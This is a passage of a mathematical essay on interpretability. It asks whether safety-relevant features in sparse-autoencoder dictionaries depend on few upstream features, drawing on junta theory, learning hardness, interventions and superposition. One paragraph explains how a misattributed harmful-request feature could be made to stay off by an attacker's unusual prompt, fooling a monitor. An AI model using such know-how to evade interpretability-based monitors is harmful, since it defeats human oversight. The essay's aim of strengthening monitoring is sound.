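If one assumes low total influence instead of low degree, a *decision list* replaces the junta. A decision list is an ordered list of if-then rules. Each rule checks whether certain inputs are all on, and the first rule that applies determines the output. Filmus and Minzer proved that a function with total influence $K$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of input settings, with a decision list whose rules each check at most $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$ inputs, though the number of rules is unlimited. The OR needs 200 rules with one input each, and an exception for fiction could go at the top of the list.

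Dinur and colleagues also show that a nearly low-degree function of rare inputs is nearly constant. For degree 1, the error of the best constant is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon} + p$. If a safety feature, such as one for deception, is on for one token in 100,000, then predicting "always off" is 99.999% accurate, and a theorem that allows an overall error of 1% guarantees nothing useful. The error has to be small compared with how often the feature is on. For the same reason, experimenters should report explained variance, or accuracy on the tokens where the feature is active, instead of overall accuracy.

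### Exactly k features on

A TopK SAE keeps exactly $k$ features at each token, whereas the BatchTopK variant keeps $k$ only on average, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Researchers introduced the variant because some inputs contain more structure than others, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The combinations that a TopK SAE produces lie on a *slice* of the cube, the set of all combinations with exactly $k$ of $n$ inputs on, which mathematicians have studied separately.

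On a slice the inputs are not independent, because turning one on means turning another off. More than one polynomial can represent the same function there, so the function's degree is defined as the smallest degree among them. The set of relevant inputs can also be ambiguous. Filmus and Ihringer (2018), in *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas*, point out that the number of active inputs inside a group determines the number outside it, so a function of that count can be described as depending on either the inputs in the group or the inputs outside it.

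*Junta threshold for low degree Boolean functions on the slice* (Filmus, 2023) shows that if $k \ge 2d$ and $n \ge 2k$, every Boolean function of degree $d$ on the slice depends on at most $m(d)$ inputs, a number that doesn't grow with $n$. If $k < 2d$, no such limit exists.

An example with $d = 3$ shows why the threshold is $2d$. Suppose we divide the inputs into groups of three, multiply the inputs within each group, and add the products. With $k = 5$, at most one group can be completely on, so the sum is always 0 or 1. This gives a Boolean function of degree 3 that depends on every group, however many there are. With $k = 6$, two groups can be completely on together, so the sum can reach 2 and the function is no longer Boolean.

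Filmus doesn't discuss SAEs, so what follows is an inference. In a TopK SAE with $k = 32$, the theorem would cover any later feature of degree up to 16 in the dictionary's features. Dictionaries are far larger than 64, so they meet the condition on $n$. The size of the junta might be a problem, though, because Filmus's proof gives no practical value for $m(d)$ when $k$ is near the threshold. Filmus and Ihringer earlier showed that the limit on junta size is the same as on the full cube, which is at most 12 for degree 3, but only when $k$ exceeds $C^d$ for some constant $C$.

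A more serious problem is that the theorem is about exact degree. Filmus and Ihringer cite an approximate version by Keller and Klein, which requires an error below $(k/n)^{O(d)}$. With 32 of a million features on and $d = 3$, the error would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion even if the exponent were exactly 3. If 32 of 32,000 features are on, each is on for 1 input in 1,000 on average, and the OR of 200 features is again close to linear without being close to a small junta. I think the slice theorem is weak evidence that real features have few inputs.

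### Correlated features

For inputs with arbitrary correlations, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, generalise the Fourier expansion. They start from a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, which splits a function into one piece for each set $S$ of inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_S f_S(x_S).$$

Each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs, so the piece for a pair contains only what neither input explains alone. If the inputs are fair coins, the pieces are exactly the Fourier terms. In the general case, Ferrere and colleagues show that each piece is a constant times

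$$\psi_S(x) = \frac{\pm 1}{2^{|S|}\, p_S(x_S)},$$

where the sign is the parity of the inputs in $S$ and $p_S(x_S)$ is the probability of their current values. As long as every combination of inputs has some chance of occurring, the decomposition exists and is unique.

Suppose A and B are each on half the time and agree with probability $q$, and let $f$ be A AND B. The piece for the pair then accounts for a share $(1-q)/(2-q)$ of the variance of $f$. That share is a third when A and B are independent, 9% when they agree 90% of the time, and 1% when they agree 99% of the time. So the more often A and B agree, the better a sum of separate terms for A and B approximates $f$, even though $f$ is still an AND.

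When features are correlated, the pieces for different inputs can also be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total. At 90% agreement, about 40% of the variance comes from the overlap between A's piece and B's piece, and there is no way to assign that share to either one.

When A and B always fire together, the decomposition is no longer unique. "A AND B" is then the same function as "A OR B", and it equals A, B, and any weighted average of the two. The function depends on one input, but the data don't determine which. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) excludes such cases by assumption. Ferrere and colleagues say that no canonical choice is known, and pick a solution by penalising large coefficients. The result then depends on the penalty, since penalising squared coefficients would split the credit evenly between A and B, while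 penalising only absolute values would not determine the split.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training an SAE to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, so they may well end up as a single dictionary entry. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that standard SAEs also have trouble with features that are merely correlated.

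Missing combinations are a problem even when no two features are perfectly correlated, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of even forty features. Ferrere and colleagues therefore keep only the pieces that depend on one input, or on at most two. On six datasets with 13 to 233 binary inputs, these pieces reproduced between 66% and 100% of the variance in the outputs of trained models. This is encouraging for the claim that the functions are simple, but a dictionary of a million features has 500 billion pairs.

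The ambiguity is harmless for a monitor only while A and B keep occurring together. Suppose a harmful-request feature depends on A, but an auditor has concluded that it depends on B. Both explanations make the same predictions on ordinary text. But if an attacker finds an unusual prompt with B and not A, the feature will stay off when the auditor expects it to turn on. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to set A and B separately by hand, which puts the model in a state that its normal inputs never produce.

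Some of the classical theory still holds under milder correlations. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) extends several theorems about influential inputs to networks in which each input interacts directly with only a few others and correlations weaken with distance. It is unknown whether the features of a language model form such a network.

### Influence as soft sparsity

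We can't expect exact juntas, so it makes sense to use a looser notion of "few inputs". *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) proposes total influence, by analogy with linear regression, where statisticians often limit the sum of the absolute weights instead of the number of nonzero weights. This allows many small weights but forces most of the effect into a few large ones. Limiting total influence does something similar for functions of on/off inputs. For instance, the average of $s$ inputs has a total influence of 1 in Biau's measure, whatever $s$ is.

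Biau considers *monotone* functions, whose value never falls when an input turns on. For these, one can estimate an input's influence by comparing the average output when the input is on and when it is off. Biau's procedure does this on half the data, keeps the inputs whose estimated influence is above a cutoff, and uses the other half to estimate the Fourier terms that involve small groups of those inputs. With $n$ examples and total influence at most $K$, the mean squared error is at most of order $K/\sqrt{\log n}$. The number of available inputs hardly affects this bound and can be almost exponential in $n$.

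However, the bound improves very slowly. Halving it requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Biau also proves a lower bound of order $K^2/(\log n)^{3/2}$, so no method could do dramatically better in the worst case.

The setting also excludes the invented harmful-request rule, which isn't monotone because turning on "fiction" turns it off. Biau assumes that every input is on half the time, and leaves inputs that are almost always on or off to future work. The OR of 200 rare features suggests why such inputs are hard to handle. Comparing averages would give each input an influence of 0.82, for a total of 164, so the rule wouldn't count as sparse even in this looser sense. The averages would also be hard to estimate, since a sample of 10,000 inputs contains only about ten in which a given upstream feature is on.

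## How hard is it to find the few inputs that matter?

Even if a safety-relevant feature depends on only a few earlier features, someone still has to find them among thousands or millions of candidates. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) credits Blum and Langley (1994) with introducing this problem. A learner sees random combinations of values for $n$ inputs, each with the output of an unknown $k$-junta (a function of at most $k$ of those inputs), and must predict the output for new combinations. The difficulty depends heavily on whether the learner can choose the combinations or only observe them.

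### Little data, but a long search

Suppose the harmful-request feature depends on five of the 16,000 upstream features in a small dictionary. We assume for now that each upstream feature is on half the time, independently of the others.

The learner doesn't need much data. Two different rules with at most five inputs each give different outputs for at least 1/32 of all input combinations. This follows from the same fact about polynomials that Nisan and Szegedy's proof uses. Each random example therefore has at least a 1 in 32 chance of eliminating a given wrong rule. There are about $9 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose five inputs and $2^{32}$ truth tables for each choice, yet about 2,250 examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong rules with 99% probability. For small $k$, the number of examples needed is about $2^k \log n$, up to a factor of $k$.

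Brute-force search checks every set of five inputs for two examples that agree on all five but have different outputs. If it finds no such pair, it fills in a truth table from the examples and returns it. Checking every set at a billion sets per second takes about 280 years. Ten thousand machines could finish in ten days, but a sixth input would multiply the work by almost 2,700. A dictionary of a million features has about $8 \times 10^{27}$ sets of five. In general, the running time grows like $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number of inputs.

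### Why parity is the hard case

Many rules don't require this search. An AND of three inputs is on a quarter of the time when a given input is on, and never when that input is off. A learner can therefore check the 16,000 inputs one at a time and keep those that correlate with the output. This works for the invented harmful-request rule too.

Testing inputs in groups of four or fewer fails when the output is the parity of five inputs. Fixing any four of them still leaves the output on exactly half the time, so testing four of the right inputs together reveals nothing unusual.

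The *statistical-query* bound turns this into a theorem about every algorithm that uses data only to estimate averages. In each query, the algorithm chooses a test function with values between −1 and 1 and gets an estimate of its correlation with the output. The squares of the test function's Fourier coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation above 0.01 with it. An estimate near zero therefore rules out at most 10,000 of the $9 \times 10^{18}$ parities of five inputs, so the algorithm may need hundreds of trillions of queries. In general, it needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ queries, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $k$.

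We can get around this bound if the data are perfect. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, parity is a sum, so each example gives one linear equation, and a little over 16,000 examples are enough to solve for the inputs. But a small share of wrong outputs ruins the solution, and we should expect a real feature to have exceptions to any short rule. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for learning sparse parities with noise. If none exists, learning juntas from random examples takes time $n^{\Omega(k)}$ whatever the method (Lange and Qiao, 2025, *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*).

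### Faster algorithms

Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio found the first real improvement on brute force by combining correlation tests with linear equations. Every Boolean function can be written as a polynomial modulo 2. Parity has degree 1 in this form, and an AND of five inputs has degree 5. Their method relies on the fact that a function with no correlation to any small group of inputs must have low degree.

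With $k = 5$, an algorithm can first compare the output with the parity of every group of up to three inputs. There are about $7 \times 10^{11}$ such groups, 13 million times fewer than the sets in the brute-force search. If a group's parity correlates with the output, the group contains relevant inputs, and the algorithm splits the examples by the values of the group's inputs and repeats the search in each part. If no group's parity correlates with the output, the rule must be constant or a parity of four or five inputs, and the algorithm can find it by solving linear equations.

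For general $k$, checking all groups of up to $d$ inputs takes about $n^d$ steps. If that fails, the equations have about $n^{k-d}$ unknowns, and solving them takes $n^{\omega(k-d)}$ steps. Here $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication: multiplying two $m \times m$ matrices takes about $m^\omega$ steps. The two costs are equal when $d = \omega k/(\omega+1)$, so the total is

$$n^{\frac{\omega}{\omega+1}k}.$$

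With $\omega \approx 2.376$, the best value known at the time, this gives the published running time of $n^{0.7k}$. In 2012, Valiant used matrix multiplication to speed up the search for correlated groups as well, reducing its running time from $n^d$ to about $n^{\omega d/3}$. Setting the two running times equal again gives $n^{\omega k/4}$, the published $n^{0.6k}$.

Matrix multiplication has since become faster in theory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4. Putting 9/4 into the two formulas gives exponents of $9k/13 \approx 0.69k$ and $9k/16 \approx 0.56k$. These are calculations from the formulas, not published results, and they assume that the new method also works modulo 2. The gain wouldn't help in practice. With schoolbook matrix multiplication, where $\omega = 3$, both formulas give $0.75k$. Even at $0.56k$, finding ten inputs among 16,000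 would take on the order of $10^{23}$ steps.

### When inputs are skewed or correlated

Correlation tests fail to find the inputs to a parity function only because each input is on exactly half the time. If each of the five inputs is instead on 10% of the time, each has a correlation of about 0.26 with the output, and roughly a thousand examples are enough to find all five. At 40%, the correlation is only about 0.0016, and the learner needs more than ten million examples.

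Kalai and Teng showed in 2008 that this is typical. An input's correlation with the output depends on how often the other relevant inputs are on, through a polynomial that is zero only at special values. If every input's frequency moves by a small random amount, the correlations of all relevant inputs almost certainly become large enough to measure. Finding them then takes time polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$. Chandrasekaran and Klivans call the hardness of juntas "extremely brittle" for this reason. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved that even ID3, a standard greedy method for growing decision trees, learns juntas in this setting.

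Dictionary features are on much less than half the time, so the computationally hard case may rarely come up. But because the features are rare, the main limit is the amount of data. If three independent features are each on for one token in 1,000, their AND is on for one token in a billion.

Correlations between features can also make irrelevant inputs correlate with the output. "Laboratory glassware" will correlate with the harmful-request feature because it appears in the same texts as "dangerous substance". Chandrasekaran and Klivans solve this for *Markov random fields*, the kind of network to which Koehler and colleagues' theorems apply. Each input in such a network has a few direct neighbours and is independent of everything else given those neighbours' values. So the algorithm measures each input's correlation with the output only among examples where the input's neighbours have the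 same values. For an irrelevant input, this correlation is exactly zero. For a relevant one, after small random shifts like Kalai and Teng's, at least one setting of the neighbours almost certainly gives a measurable correlation.

The algorithm takes polynomial time if $k$ and the number of neighbours grow no faster than $\log n$, but its guarantee assumes that no input is very rare. If a feature is on for one token in 100,000 and has ten neighbours, and $k$ is 5, a single factor in the bound on the number of examples is about $10^{66}$. Comparing otherwise similar examples is still sensible in experiments, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes with real features.

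### A lower bound from cryptography

These algorithms exploit particular distributions. In Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, there is strong evidence that no algorithm works quickly on all of them. The evidence comes from *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem on which much of modern cryptography relies. Someone picks a secret list $s$ of $n$ numbers. The solver sees many random lists $a$, each with the value of

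$$\langle a, s\rangle + e \bmod q,$$

where $\langle a, s\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $e$ is a small random error. Without errors, linear equations would reveal $s$. With them, it appears to be very hard even to tell these values from random numbers. Vardi takes $q = n^2$ and errors of size about $\sqrt n$.

He uses two assumptions. The stronger one is that no algorithm can tell the difference in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The weaker one is that no algorithm can do so in time $2^{O(n^\beta)}$, for some fixed $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1.

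The proof uses a junta learner to break an encryption scheme by Regev. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the scheme's public key, but decrypting it requires the secret list $s$. An attacker can therefore encrypt as many random bits as she likes and give the learner each encrypted message as an input and the original bit as the output. The function to be learned is decryption, so a successful learner could decrypt new messages.

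Decryption normally uses the whole message, so it isn't a junta. Vardi cuts the message into blocks and replaces each block with a table listing the block's contribution for each possible value of the matching part of the secret. The real secret selects one entry from each table, and decryption reads only those entries. Longer blocks mean fewer entries to read but much larger tables. Rounding the entries further reduces the number of relevant bits.

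Let $N$ be the number of inputs to the junta. Under the stronger assumption, no algorithm learns juntas of $\log N$ inputs in time

$$N^{o\left(\log N/(\log\log N)^2\right)},$$

while brute force takes $N^{O(\log N)}$. The exponents differ by a factor of only $(\log\log N)^2$. For juntas of $k$ inputs, the gap is a factor of $\log k \cdot \log\log N$. The weaker assumption still rules out polynomial-time learning once $k$ reaches about $(\log N)^{1/\beta - 1}(\log\log N)^2$. These bounds apply even to learners that return an unreadable predictor instead of a list of inputs, and to learners that do only slightly better than guessing. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 from two less widely studied assumptions.

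However, we can conclude very little from this result about finding five inputs among 16,000. It requires $k$ to grow with $N$, since brute force takes polynomial time for any fixed $k$. At $N = 16{,}000$, $(\log\log N)^2$ is about 14, as large as $\log N$, so the excluded exponent is only about 1 before constants. The examples are also tables of encrypted data, which look nothing like features on ordinary text. Vardi leaves open whether the same hardness holds when the inputs are fair coin flips.

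### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was for many years the standard assumption behind lower bounds of this kind. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of simple conditions on $n$ on/off variables, takes time exponential in $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a machine-checked proof in Lean, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mazor and Pass have since found a simpler argument. The new algorithms aren't practical. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

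The refutation doesn't contradict either of Vardi's assumptions, because he assumes that LWE is hard and doesn't derive this from ETH. A faster 3-SAT algorithm could still help solve LWE, since one can rewrite an LWE problem as conditions on Boolean variables. But the secret alone takes about $2n\log n$ of these variables, and a running time slightly below exponential in that number can still be far above $2^n$.

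Cryptographers have used the refutation to attack relatives of LWE. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, derives an attack on a version in which the random lists follow an algebraic pattern. The attack takes time $2^{o(n)}$ only if the logarithm of the error size grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. It does not cover Vardi's setting, where that logarithm is too large, at about half of $\log n$, and the lists have no pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, lists slightly subexponential attacks on structured problems as a consequence of the refutation, but reports that Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream systems without such structure.

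A September 2026 result unrelated to ETH comes closer. Han, Gao and Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*, solve unstructured LWE in time $2^{\Theta(n/\log\log n)}$ in two cases. In the first, the modulus is a power of $n$, like Vardi's, but the errors are much smaller. In the second, the errors can be as large as his, but the modulus must be much larger. Neither case covers his combination, but extending the algorithm to it would refute the stronger assumption. It would not refute the weaker one, because $n/\log\log n$ eventually exceeds $n^\beta$ for every $\beta$ below 1. Vardi's result on polynomial-time learning is therefore safer than his bound that nearly matches brute force.

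### Interventions make the search cheap

These bounds all apply to a learner who only observes examples. An interpretability researcher can also intervene by setting the upstream features to a chosen combination of values and observing the output, which learning theorists call a *membership query*.

If we can query the feature on input combinations we choose, a binary search finds the relevant inputs quickly. The search starts with one combination that turns the feature on and another that leaves it off. It takes half of the inputs on which they differ and changes those in the first combination to their values in the second. If the feature turns off, that half contains a relevant input; otherwise, the other half does. Each query halves the number of candidates, so about 14 queries narrow 16,000 inputs to one. Finding five inputs this way takes about 70 queries, and reading the truth table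 takes another 32.

Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, prove that this is essentially the best possible. A randomised learner needs on the order of $k\log n + 2^k$ queries, which is 102 in this example, ignoring constant factors and the extra queries needed to make failure unlikely. If the experimenter must plan every query in advance, for instance to run them all in parallel, the number rises to between about 450 and 2,200. Both figures are far smaller than the number of sets, $9 \times 10^{18}$.

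Binary search also finds the inputs to an OR, which disabling one feature at a time misses. It moves from a combination of inputs where the feature is on to one where it is off, so at some point changing a single input must switch the feature off, whether the rule is an AND, an OR or a parity.

### Combinations that never occur

However, many queries put the model in states that no text produces. A random combination of 16,000 features has about 8,000 of them on, while Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active on an average token, in a far larger dictionary. A later feature's behavior in such a state may have no bearing on its behavior in normal use.

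An experimenter can narrow the search by starting from two real prompts. If each has 300 active features, they differ on at most 600, so a binary search for one that matters takes only about ten queries. But the search tests mixtures of the two prompts' features, and these may be combinations that never occur, such as "asks for instructions" without any of the grammar features that normally accompany it.

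Lange and Qiao prove a worst-case limit for learners that must either return a nearly optimal rule for the data they get or report that the data don't fit their assumptions. For such learners, queries give at most a polynomial speed-up over learning from random examples. If sparse parity with noise is hard, no such learner runs in time $n^{o(k)}$, even on fair-coin inputs. In the proof, a function with coin-flip outputs answers the queries, and the learner sees only the examples whose real output matches that function. The queries then carry no information about the real rule, but the learner must still get those examples right or reject them.

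A trained network is probably much more regular than a table of coin flips, so I don't take this as a forecast. But it does mean that the hundred-query figure depends on the model following the same rule for artificial combinations of inputs as for natural ones.

One compromise is to learn from pairs of similar examples. Bshouty and colleagues studied learners whose examples form a random walk, each differing only slightly from the one before. Others later showed that juntas can be learned from such examples in polynomial time. Kanade and Mossel extended the result to Markov random fields, for juntas of up to about $\log n$ inputs. The practical equivalent would be to edit real prompts one word at a time and record which features change. Every combination of features would then come from real text, though changing one word usually changes many features at once.

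### Testing for few inputs without finding them

Checking whether a function has few relevant inputs takes fewer queries than identifying them. Fischer and colleagues gave the first such *junta test* for general $k$ in 2004, and Blais later reduced the number of queries to the order of $k \log k + k/\varepsilon$. The test accepts every $k$-junta and rejects, with high probability, any function that differs from all $k$-juntas on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of input combinations. For $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 60 queries regardless of dictionary size, again ignoring constants.

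The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs because the test first divides the inputs at random into blocks, with enough blocks that five relevant inputs would probably land in five different ones. It then searches for blocks that affect the output. If it finds more than five, the function depends on more than five inputs and can't be a 5-junta.

This guarantee is too strict for real features. If three upstream features nearly determine a later one and a thousand others have slight effects, the test may either accept or reject. A *tolerant* test must accept any function close enough to a junta, which is harder. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2026) links that problem to learning ANDs from data that fit them only approximately. Standard junta tests also measure distance over uniformly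 random combinations of inputs, where a function that is nearly always off on real text could behave quite differently.

### Finding circuits when the weights are known

Unlike these learners, researchers can read every weight of the network, but this doesn't make the search easy in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves this for multilayer perceptrons. It formalises many versions of the search for a *circuit*, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. In one version, the goal is to find a small set of neurons that still produces the right output when all the others are removed.

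Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem intractable, such as 3-SAT. (The refutation of ETH doesn't change this, since the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far from polynomial.) Many stay hard even if the circuit or network is small in some respect, and many are hard even to approximate.

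This is consistent with finding a 5-junta in a hundred queries, because in that problem we know in advance that only five inputs matter. A safety researcher starts without that guarantee. In a network where thousands of neurons each contribute something, many overlapping sets of neurons may suffice, and finding the smallest one is a different problem.

The hardness results are for the worst possible networks, and trained ones may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also identify weaker goals that are always feasible. For example, one can look for a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, rather than the smallest working circuit. A binary search can find such a circuit by locating the point at which the behaviour fails when neurons are removed in a fixed order.

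## What kinds of Boolean function do transformers compute and learn?

A feature in a language model is a function that layers compute using weights learned by gradient descent. The architecture and the training method both make some functions more likely than others. The likely functions tend to be simple in some sense, but in most of these senses a simple function can still depend on thousands of inputs.

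### What one neuron can compute

For inputs that are 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute AND, because

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The invented harmful-request rule also fits in one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1)$, where $x_3$ is "fiction".

A single neuron can add up 5,000 weighted inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold, which takes more weights than adding up a few inputs but no more neurons. Parity does take more neurons as the number of inputs grows. For two inputs, $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 when exactly one of them is on, and the same construction gives the parity of $k$ inputs with $k$ neurons.

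### Many ANDs in one layer

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own neuron. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a layer needs far fewer if only a few features are on at once. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. The next step reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets include both features.

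Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both "asks for instructions" and "dangerous substance". If only those two features are on, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If "dangerous substance" is on together with an unrelated feature such as "French text", about 10 of the 100 neurons also read the unrelated feature. Those 10 output 1 by mistake, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. This error is called *interference*. With twenty unrelated features on instead of one, the average would be about 2, even though the AND is still off.

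The number of neurons only has to grow like a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of features, if the number of active features and the error are fixed. If the features reach the layer in superposition, the number of neurons has to grow like a power of $m$. The exponent is 1/2 in the paper's theorem and 2/3 in its abstract. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. A deep network of width $d$ can then imitate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

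They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND, so training doesn't need to build these functions from scratch. One can read out an AND by splitting the neurons into those whose weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The two groups respond equally on average when only one feature is on, but the same-sign group responds more strongly when both are on, so the difference between the groups gives the AND.

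*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions the activations need for all the ANDs to be readable when features lie in random directions and each AND has its own threshold unit. If $k$ of $m$ features are on and $k$ is very small compared with $m$, the activations need between $2k\ln m$ and $16k\ln m$ dimensions, depending on where the thresholds lie and how one counts errors. Errors come in bursts because one noisy feature can spoil many of the ANDs that use it. It therefore takes more dimensions to make the average number of errors approach zero than to make an error-free result very likely.

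For 300 active features out of 34 million, roughly the numbers in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary, the more general formulas give about 77,000 to 111,000 dimensions, whereas activations typically have thousands. So a model probably can't compute every pairwise AND this way without errors, but it needs only some of them, and its features don't have to lie in random directions.

### A limit on the number of functions

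*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute $m'$ ANDs, however the network computes them. The weights must specify which ANDs the network computes, and there are so many possible choices that specifying one takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. A layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. The bound also holds if the network may make some errors, though this requires a more careful proof.

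Ignoring constants, a layer of 10,000 neurons could compute around ten million features. Storing features without computing anything takes far fewer neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. For pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the limit, where $m'$ is the number of features computed.

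The same counting suggests that limited capacity favours rules with few inputs. Specifying 5,000 arbitrary inputs out of 34 million takes over a thousand times as many bits as specifying two. This applies only to arbitrary choices, though, and the weak signals from other features that a neuron picks up through superposition use no extra capacity.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

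In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Its task was to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, few of which were nonzero at once, using 50 neurons. Its error was lower than a network could reach by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced this advantage to a flaw in the setup. The architecture mixed other inputs into each target, so the network was learning $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ for a random-looking matrix $M$. Without $M$, the advantage disappeared.

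In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best baseline without superposition had about 26 times the loss. Each input activated its own "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve codewords. Moving one input's activations onto the neurons of another codeword of the same length switched the strongest output to the other input every time.

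So training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it did in this toy model depended on the loss. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability of the next token, and these experiments don't show what that loss produces. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites evidence from perturbation experiments that large language models correct errors in individual features, as Hänni and colleagues' deep construction would require.

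*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on the pairwise AND task, with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. The networks learned a different circuit from the one in the theory. Every neuron received every input, with one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25. To compute the AND of a pair, the network added the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs matched and subtracted the outputs of neurons whose weights differed. These contributions cancel when only one of the two inputs is on, but when both are on, the neurons with two positive weights dominate. With ten or more inputs on at once, the networks tended to learn worse solutions, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

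Apart from interference, each output in Newgas's circuit depends on only two inputs, even though every neuron contributes to every output. An auditor who judged the size of an output's function by counting neurons would greatly overestimate it.

### Training tends to find insensitive functions

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers with random weights mostly compute functions of very low average sensitivity, or total influence. The researchers also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned insensitive functions first and more sensitive ones later. Once they fitted every label, the transformers computed less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. On juntas, transformers predicted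 new examples almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the errors.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, explain part of this bias. Attention averages over all $N$ positions, so one bit contributes only about $1/N$ to the result. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can amplify such a small difference, but only if the activations happen to be almost constant, which is rare among random weights. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings of sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes the output, once the strings are long enough. For a model with $D$ dimensions and $L$ layers, the number of such strings is at least

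$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}.$$

Parity has no strings of sensitivity zero, since flipping any bit changes the output. Neither does a function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. By the theorem, transformers with random weights therefore almost never compute either function on sufficiently long strings. The theorem doesn't rule out majority, which has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero.

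Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits. Every transformer trained on majority or on the first bit learned it perfectly, but those trained on parity failed. The success on the first bit shows that the theorem has little bearing on practical lengths, as the researchers acknowledge.

The success on majority matters more here, because no small subset of the 100 bits predicts the result well. Majority's average sensitivity is about 8, compared with 1 for copying the first bit and 100 for parity. So a bias towards low sensitivity disfavours parities but still allows functions that depend on many inputs.

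Sparse parities gave different results in the two studies. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned the parity of four bits out of 40. Kövér and colleagues used parities of at least five bits out of 100 and saw much the same pattern as for full parity. The larger search probably explains some of the difference, because there are about 91,000 ways to choose four bits out of 40 and about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100.

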